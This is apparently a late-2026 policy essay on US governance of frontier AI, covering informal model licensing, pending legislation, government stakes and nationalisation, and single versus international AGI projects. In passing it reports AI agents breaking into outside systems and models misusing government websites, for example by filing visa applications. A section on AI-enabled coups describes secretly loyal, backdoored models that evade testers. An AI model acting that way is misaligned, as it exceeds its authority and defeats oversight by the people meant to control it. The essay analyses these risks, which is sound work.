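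On 8 November, ABC News carried an Associated Press report that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story relied on two unnamed former officials, but it fits The Information's October report of a plan to move three senior staff there. Supporters think the change could bring the centre more influence and money, while critics fear the White House could soften findings to please the industry.

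Nobody has produced evidence that a result was altered. But if the centre's staff answer to the White House and publish nothing, outsiders can't tell whether a company was held back because its model was dangerous or because the president disliked its chief executive. This is less of a problem for car safety regulators because they publish their crash test results.

### The case for calling it licensing

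*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, makes the fullest version of the argument. Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the think tank, which is on the left, argues that the administration now decides what standards a new model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. He thinks these steps together amount to licensing, though no single one does. Conner wrote about the subject again in Lawfare in October, so the two articles are not independent support for each other.

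People with different politics have reached a similar conclusion. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the system a "de facto licensing regime" and expects it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's policy. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology described it as a system of soft compliance. She thinks a company has no room to refuse once the White House decides its model is a security risk.

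Whether Ji is right depends on what happens to companies that refuse the review, and there is little evidence about that. The closest case is the export order against Fable 5, but that dispute was about a specific flaw in a model already on sale, so it doesn't establish that the government would punish a company just for skipping the review. OpenAI was preparing its own launch two weeks later, and the possibility of punishment may have been enough to discourage it from refusing.

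"Licensing" therefore fairly describes how the government treated GPT-5.6, but not the law. Real licensing would be better for the companies in one respect. If the Food and Drug Administration refuses to approve a drug, it has to give reasons, and the manufacturer can challenge the decision in court. OpenAI had no published standard to meet and no formal decision to appeal.

Conner also worries about favouritism. He imagines the White House giving the Republican Party early access to a new model before an election and denying it to the Democrats, or holding back one company's model while letting a competitor in which the president's family has invested release its own. Under a secret system, voters might never learn of such favouritism. Conner accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that another administration might have acted against Anthropic's models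 too. He objects mainly to one person having that power without rules.

It is also unclear who in the government uses this power. Axios reports that Cairncross, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Lutnick were leading the work together in August, with no single office in charge. Amazon contacted Bessent about Fable 5, although he doesn't directly oversee AI testing (Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026)). A start-up may not know whom to call, whereas a large company can call all three men.

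### What Congress could do instead

The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced on 23 July with Democrat Lori Trahan among the cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes requirements that vary with the developer's size, including independent audits, risk management plans, and reports of serious incidents. Trahan wants frontier AI overseen by a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned", instead of by the national security agencies.

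The bill would mostly regulate how companies manage risk, so officials wouldn't have to approve each model and would have fewer chances to favour some companies' launches over others. Audits can also catch problems that a 30-day test can miss, such as poor security inside a company. But they are too slow to help when testers discover an urgent danger, such as a model that can shut down power stations.

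For that kind of emergency, Conner wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict a model. The government would have to disclose when it used the power, courts could review that use, and Congress might be able to overrule it. A review agency created by law could run the tests and apply the restriction. Congress could, for example, let the agency stop a release for 14 days and then require it to persuade a judge that the danger was real. A company would know how long it might have to wait, which it doesn't know now.

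CAISI could become that agency. On 25 June, the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Obernolte to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). A legal basis would make the centre harder to abolish, but wouldn't by itself stop the White House from directing its staff. To prevent that, Congress would have to protect the director from dismissal or require the centre to publish its findings, without the details that would help an attacker.

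Another possibility is a regulator modelled on FINRA, the private body that supervises American stockbrokers and is itself overseen by a federal agency. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* said in July that the industry and the administration might soon agree on one. Google has proposed something similar, in which an industry-backed body would check voluntary safety audits under federal oversight. Such a body could pay enough to hire people who understand frontier models. But FINRA oversees thousands of firms, while only a handful of companies build frontier models. A regulator funded by so few companies would find it harder to stand up to any of them.

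The companies want different things from Congress. Anthropic supports mandatory testing and giving the government the power to block dangerous models. OpenAI wants one national standard to replace state laws, while Anthropic wants to keep the state laws unless the federal standard is at least as strong. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia oppose early limits on open-weight models.

### The position in December 2026

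Congress hadn't settled any of this. As of 17 September, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Representative Suhas Subramanyam had been trying to add rules on containing models to the FRONTIER Act after the break-in by OpenAI's agents (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

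The framework was still secret when Conner (2026) wrote about it in *The Many Open Questions* on 13 October. He didn't know which models it covered, or whether a company in the review could still share its model with an allied government. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, tests American models and could lose early access to them if Washington decided that foreign governments weren't trusted partners.

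Meanwhile, the administration had started to use mandatory language. On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had misused government and other websites, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told all AI companies to report such incidents immediately and repair the harm. One of Anthropic's models had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website. According to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), the force said reporting was "not optional". It cited a memorandum of understanding with the leading AI companies but no law, and didn't say what would happen to a company that failed to report an incident.

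## Should the government run frontier training itself?

Throughout the disputes of 2026, private companies chose which frontier models to train, hired the researchers and paid for the chips. The government mostly pressured them over what they did with finished models. Some people want the government to go much further, either because they think no company can protect such a valuable technology from spies or because they don't trust the executives who control it.

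### From customer to owner

The table lists five roles the government could play, starting with the one that gives it the least command over frontier training.

| Role | Example or proposal | Who decides what to train? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with four AI companies, worth up to $200 million each | The companies |
| Guard | The security partnerships Trump ordered in NSPM-11 | The companies, under security conditions they accept |
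| Shareholder | The government's stake in the chipmaker Intel | The company's directors |
| Leader of a joint project | A merger of the leading laboratories under government direction | Officials, with the companies' managers |
| Owner | Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory that the government owns and a contractor runs | Officials |

By late 2026, the government was buying from AI companies and guarding them, and had talked about becoming a shareholder. In June, Trump said that AI companies might give up "pieces" of themselves in an arrangement "where the American public essentially becomes a partner", according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). His administration had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM, but no legal mechanism existed for giving Americans shares in AI companies, as Stan (2026) noted in *Trump eyes public stake in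 $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*.

OpenAI then discussed giving the government 5% of the company, according to a Financial Times story summarised in BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026). The stake would be worth about $42 billion at June's valuation of $850 billion. Anthropic and the White House hadn't discussed anything similar by early July, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026).

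A 5% stake in OpenAI would bring the government money but very little control. The government's stake in Intel is about twice as large, yet it has no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. By contrast, a single "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which the government obtained in 2025, lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving production abroad. A stake in OpenAI could also bias the government, because the Commerce Department would be testing, and perhaps restricting, competitors' models while the Treasury profited from OpenAI's success.

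Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to have real voting power in AI companies. According to Roll Call, the bill he published in June would require any AI company with annual sales above $200 million to pay a one-time tax by giving half of its stock to a public fund. Seven people chosen by the president and confirmed by the Senate would run the fund and vote its shares. Sanders expects them to vote against decisions that would destroy large numbers of jobs.

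Sanders also estimated that the fund would initially pay each person about $1,000 a year, or $340 billion for 340 million people. The bill limits annual spending to 5% of the stock's average value, so the fund would need about $6.8 trillion in stock. Half of Anthropic, at its value on its first day of trading in November, would have supported annual payments of about $130 per person. The fund couldn't sell its shares, so even those payments would depend on the company paying dividends, and Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies don't make a profit.

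### Aschenbrenner's prediction

In June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in *IV. The Project*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, that the government would be in charge of building superintelligence by 2027 or 2028. He expected a frightening demonstration, such as a model breaking into critical systems by itself, to alarm Washington around 2026 or 2027. The leading laboratories would then merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

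He didn't expect the government to seize the companies. He thought the arrangement would look more like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps with a joint venture between AI companies, cloud providers and the government. The companies could sell civilian products once the most dangerous period had passed.

Aschenbrenner's prediction has partly come true. Mythos alarmed Washington in the spring of 2026, about when he expected such a shock. But officials responded with a voluntary review and an export order, and the companies are still competitors. His deadline hasn't passed, so the rest could still happen.

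Aschenbrenner insisted that he was mainly describing what would happen, but he also argued that it should. One of his reasons was that he doubted a private company could stop China from stealing its weights if China made that a top priority. He may well be right, but the government could address this by guarding several private laboratories without choosing what they train.

His argument about speed supports a joint project better. He expected a year in which the situation would change every week. Someone might have to decide whether to delay a training run by three months because the safety tests looked ambiguous, just as intelligence reports arrived that China had stolen the weights. A regulator working through published rules would be too slow, and a chief executive might not have seen the intelligence. A president could in principle make that decision under an emergency law while the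 companies stayed private, but officials would need to understand the models long before the emergency began.

Aschenbrenner was not confident that the government would be competent. He pointed out that after Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about atomic bombs in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 in research money. The full American effort didn't start until December 1941.

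### The Commission's Manhattan Project

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body set up by Congress, made 32 recommendations, the first of which was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI (The Washington Times, 2024). The Commission defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people in every kind of thinking and would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task" (MeriTalk).

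The Commission's proposal was much closer to ordinary defence buying than its name suggests. It asked Congress to fund multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and to have the Pentagon give the industry's orders its highest priority rating, which would move them ahead of other customers' orders. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that the project would have to use contracts with AI companies, but said of the details, "We sort of left that to the executive branch."

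That left out the hardest parts of the proposal, such as who would own the resulting model and who could order a halt. The Obsolete Newsletter, written by a freelance journalist, criticised the Commission for urging a militarised race on "threadbare evidence". The criticism is fair, because the evidence that China was racing to build AGI was mixed, and announcing an American crash programme could have given China a reason to start its own.

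*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) reports on a 12-month study of how to set up and protect a national project. It describes the frontier laboratories as "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has spies inside them. If that is true, merging the laboratories wouldn't remove the spies, and it could give each of them access to more secrets unless the government vetted everyone again and kept the teams apart.

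### What the Genesis Mission does

Trump used the same comparison on 24 November 2025, when he launched a programme "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) directs the Energy Department to apply AI to science, but it doesn't order anyone to build AGI or take over a laboratory.

The department runs 17 national laboratories, which own supercomputers and decades of experimental data. Under the order, it must combine the computers and data into a single system called the American Science and Security Platform. Researchers will use the system to train models for particular sciences and build AI agents that suggest hypotheses and run experiments, in some cases with robots. For example, a model trained on old measurements of alloys might propose a new alloy for a fusion reactor, a robotic laboratory could make and test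 it, and the results would go back into the model.

The order gave the department 60 days to list at least 20 scientific problems and 270 days, until 21 August 2026, to try to show the platform working on at least one. The Department of Energy (2025) wants to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. This very ambitious aim is different from training the most capable general-purpose model.

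The order also provided no new money, since a president can't spend what Congress hasn't approved. The Energy Department also depends heavily on companies. In December 2025, it announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. One of its planned supercomputers, Solstice, is supposed to have 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If each chip is as powerful as two and a half H100s, Solstice would have about a twentieth of the computing power planned for OpenAI's data centre in New Mexico.

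The Genesis Mission therefore makes the government a bigger user of AI and a trainer of specialised models. This could give officials useful experience if they later wanted to run frontier training, but the mission doesn't put them in charge of that training.

### How well does the Manhattan Project comparison work?

**Cost.** The Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme each cost about 0.4% of America's annual economic output at their peak. That would be roughly $100 billion today, about the yearly investment committed to the Stargate data centres, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. Spending on frontier AI is therefore on a similar scale, but the comparison weakens the case for public funding, because private investors are already paying for frontier AI and none would have paid for an atomic bomb in 1942.

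**Secrecy.** The wartime government hid the atomic bomb from most of Congress and even from Vice President Harry Truman, but not from the Soviet Union, which had spies at Los Alamos. Frontier AI is already far more public. Companies have published many of the methods, hundreds of millions of people use the products, and anyone can download a model about three months behind the best. A secret project could protect new discoveries, but not what is already widely known about training large models.

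**Private ownership.** Companies did much of the work on the atomic bomb. DuPont built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. But the government owned the plants, most of which it had commissioned, and everything they produced. An AI project would begin with model weights and laboratories that already belong to shareholders. Aschenbrenner accepted that his plan would leave far more in private hands than was ever the case with nuclear weapons, since no company may possess a finished bomb.

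The atomic bomb had no commercial use, and civilian nuclear power came years later and needed different machines. The same frontier model, however, can look for flaws in a power station's software and summarise medical records. If the government kept the best models for itself, it would cut off the sales that help pay for the next ones and would probably have to replace the money.

Boeing, which Aschenbrenner also mentions, is a better comparison on this last point. It built bombers for the Air Force and used what it learned to make passenger jets. The government controlled the bombers without running the whole aircraft industry. Military and civilian AI are harder to separate because they may be almost the same model.

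Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared a German bomb. By late 1944, American investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near building one, but the project continued. A government laboratory set up to beat China might be just as hard to stop if China turned out not to be racing.

### Ackerman's case for confiscation

Spencer Ackerman, a left-wing national security journalist, wants the government to take the AI companies from their owners. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026), published on 30 October, he compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs who also threaten people's jobs and freedom. He notes that some AI researchers put the chance of human extinction above 10% but keep building it.

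Many readers thought he was proposing a bailout. He replied on 2 November in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* that the owners should get nothing, or, in his subtitle's words, "$20 and bus fare". He called this "a sovereignty question", meaning that the people must have more power than the companies, and suggested using the Defense Production Act for the confiscation.

Ackerman has a strong point about consent. If executives believe their work might kill everyone, they have no obvious right to take that risk on the public's behalf. He is less fair about a bill Anthropic supports, which would let regulators block a model that might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Ackerman reads this as permission to kill 50, but a threshold for blocking a product doesn't make it legal to hurt fewer people.

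The larger problem for Ackerman is that a takeover of Anthropic would give its models to the government whose defence secretary wanted Claude for all lawful uses. He objects to the industry "embedding itself within the Security State", and public ownership would help with that only if Congress also limited what the government could do with the models.

Opponents of nationalisation see it as an old mistake. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer argues that every major technological revolution brings calls for central management, and sometimes for state ownership. This pattern is a good reason to be suspicious of such calls, but it doesn't settle whether AI is like earlier technologies. AI can find thousands of unknown software flaws in a few weeks, which poses a different kind of risk from the propaganda that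 radio could spread.

### The price and the law

Under the Fifth Amendment, the government must pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use, which courts normally interpret as the market price. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading. That is about a third of the revenue the federal government collected in 2025 and nearly twice what it spent on defence. Borrowing that much at 4% would cost $70 billion a year in interest. Adding OpenAI at its June valuation would bring the price to $2.6 trillion, not including any purchases from Google, Meta or xAI.

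The government would get a valuable company for its money, but much of that value comes from future sales, which would shrink if officials kept the best models secret. Researchers could also resign, since buying the company's weights and contracts wouldn't oblige them to stay. Buying most of Anthropic's ordinary shares might not give the government control of the board, because the trustees of the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust hold special shares for electing directors.

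Confiscation without payment, as Ackerman wants, would almost certainly be unconstitutional. Even France's Socialist government paid shareholders when it nationalised banks and large manufacturers in 1982. The country's Constitutional Council had rejected the first version of the law partly because the payments were too low. The US government couldn't rely on the Defense Production Act either, because the Act no longer includes the power to requisition property that it had in the early 1950s.

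Sanders's bill instead calls the transfer a tax, which requires no compensation. The companies would probably argue that taking half of their stock isn't a tax. They could also argue that it is a direct tax on property, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population. That would be practically impossible for a tax on a few companies. No court has ruled on a tax quite like this one.

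A president who sent officials to run OpenAI by executive order alone would probably lose in court, for the same reason Truman did in 1952. That April, during the Korean War, Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he couldn't. No law authorised the seizure, and Congress had considered and rejected such a power five years earlier. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is at its lowest when he acts against the will of Congress.

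Congress could authorise a takeover, however, and a temporary one would be much cheaper than a purchase. The government ran the railways from the end of 1917 until March 1920 and paid their owners rent based on earlier earnings. It might rent a laboratory in the same way during an emergency. Courts would then have to set a fair rent for a company that may not yet have earned a profit, and the owners would want to know what condition their business would be in when it was returned.

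### One project or several?

Even if money and law were no obstacle, a single AGI project might not be a good idea. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, concludes that the answer is very unclear, but that putting all Western work on AGI into one project would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate too much power.

The best argument for a single project is that it would end the race between American companies. In the autumn of 2026, none of them could wait 90 days alone without risking losing its place to another. A single project would face only foreign rivals. Forethought thinks this benefit may be smaller than it looks, because regulation could also slow the companies down, and competition sometimes improves safety. For example, companies examine each other's models and publish safety research to look more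 responsible than their rivals.

Pooling chips might also lengthen the lead over China. If five companies with equal computing power combined it for one training run, that run could be five times larger than any of them could manage alone. Assuming the largest runs normally grow fourfold a year, this would bring the next one forward by about 14 months. The gain would come only once, and 14 months is an upper limit because the companies also need chips for customers and experiments. If bureaucracy then slowed the project to half the companies' pace, it would lose the gain in a little over two years. China might respond by merging its own laboratories or trying harder to sabotage the American project.

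Whether a single government project would reduce the risk of theft depends on how well the government could protect several laboratories instead. If five laboratories each have a 10% chance of having their weights stolen in a year, and the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. A single project would be safer even if it attracted many more attacks and had a 30% chance of theft. But if the government could help each of the five laboratories reduce its risk to 2%, the combined chance would fall below 10%. Forethought doesn't see why the government couldn't protect several projects, although it says it has no special expertise in security.

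The difference in concentration of power is clearer. A single project would control more resources than any one company does now, and no American rival would have the knowledge to expose its abuses. The project would also have less reason to sell its best models to everyone else, and it would work more closely with the president than several companies could. Forethought suggests limiting the central project to the first stage of training and to safety tests, so that many companies could adapt and sell models close to the frontier. But it also asks what would make the people running the project keep to those limits.

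Several of Forethought's assumptions could be wrong. The case for merging competing companies' projects would be much stronger if only one project could be made secure, or if regulation of the companies failed. OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems in 2026 while regulation was still mostly voluntary, which is some evidence that regulation could fail, but not that officials would have controlled the agents better.

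### Could AI help someone seize power?

The concern about concentrated power goes beyond high prices and favouritism. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a few people, or even one, take over a state.

People who seize power have always needed many others to help them. Soldiers have to obey, officials have to keep collecting taxes, and any of them may refuse or warn the public. Suppose each person a plotter needs has a 5% chance of refusing, independently of the others. If the plot takes 100 people, the chance that nobody refuses is 0.6%. If AI does most of the work and the plot takes only five people, the chance is 77%. Real people influence one another, so these figures only illustrate how a country loses protection when machines replace people who might refuse.

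Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally. Someone at an AI developer could secretly train a model to be loyal to them, and that model could pass on the loyalty when it helps train its successors. Or a small group could keep the most capable models to itself and use them to plan, hack and manipulate while everyone else had much weaker ones.

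Aschenbrenner uses the same danger to argue for government control. He thinks a chief executive with superintelligence could overthrow the government without employees' help, because AI would have replaced most of them. He trusts the state more because courts, laws and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained the American military for centuries, while the special governance structures of AI laboratories "collapsed the first time they were tested". He presumably meant OpenAI, whose board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days.

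But AI could remove the protection that comes from officers refusing illegal orders. A president who ran the only frontier laboratory could ask it for military systems that never refuse orders, and he would already have legal command of the forces that used them. The chief executive of a private laboratory would first have to get a model that was secretly loyal to him into those forces without the Pentagon's testers detecting it. Openly loyal military AI is therefore more dangerous under public control, while secret loyalties are a danger in any laboratory whose work outsiders can't inspect.

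The number of independent laboratories probably matters more than who owns them. If the Pentagon buys from several companies, it can use one company's model to check another's for hidden behaviour, and no executive controls them all. A company can also take the government to court, as Anthropic did in 2026. A government laboratory's director who objected to an order could resign or complain to Congress, but would find it much harder to sue. A private monopoly would also lack many of these protections, so leaving AI to the market isn't enough if one company pulls far ahead.

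Some protections would help whether the government or private companies run frontier training. Congress could give inspectors from more than one branch of government access to the training records, prevent any one person from changing a model's instructions alone, and require military AI to refuse clearly illegal orders. Aschenbrenner suggests that the Senate confirm the leaders of a government project, which would at least avoid the secrecy of 1942. The rule on illegal orders would be hard to write because people often disagree about what is legal until a court decides, but it would be better than training military AI to obey whoever gives the orders.

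### An international project

Several governments could also build AGI together. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines whether this would be desirable and what the best realistic version would look like. One note in the series, *An international project to develop AGI*, tentatively favours the idea and includes a draft treaty, although Forethought describes it as work in progress.

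An international project could ease the race between countries and reduce the danger of one government controlling everything. If Britain and Japan had to agree before anyone used the model for military purposes, an American president would find it much harder to turn it against his opponents at home. The members could also share chips and safety research. But with more governments involved, more people would have access to secrets, decisions would be slower, and members would argue about who pays. A project that included only American allies would still leave China with a reason to compete. Including China would reduce that competition, but the members would need a way to check that none of them was also running a secret project of its own.

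The United States has led joint projects with other countries before. In 1964, it helped set up Intelsat, an international satellite organisation in which countries voted roughly in proportion to their investment, so America began with a majority of the votes. Aschenbrenner proposes two levels of membership for an AI project. Close allies would develop AI together, and other countries would receive peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects and accepted safety rules. The second level resembles the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

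His model for the first level is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Roosevelt and Churchill secretly agreed to develop the atomic bomb together and not to use it without each other's consent. What happened next gives allies a reason to distrust Washington. In 1946 Congress, most of whose members didn't know about the agreement, passed a law that cut Britain off from American nuclear secrets, and Britain built its own bomb. After losing Fable 5 for 18 days in 2026, an ally might reasonably want more than a president's promise.

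A treaty approved by the Senate would be harder to abandon, though Congress could still override it in American law. Keeping copies of the weights in several member countries would protect the allies better, because no single government could take the model away from the rest. But it would also give spies more places to steal the weights from and require giving up the idea that the most advanced AI must stay in the United States.
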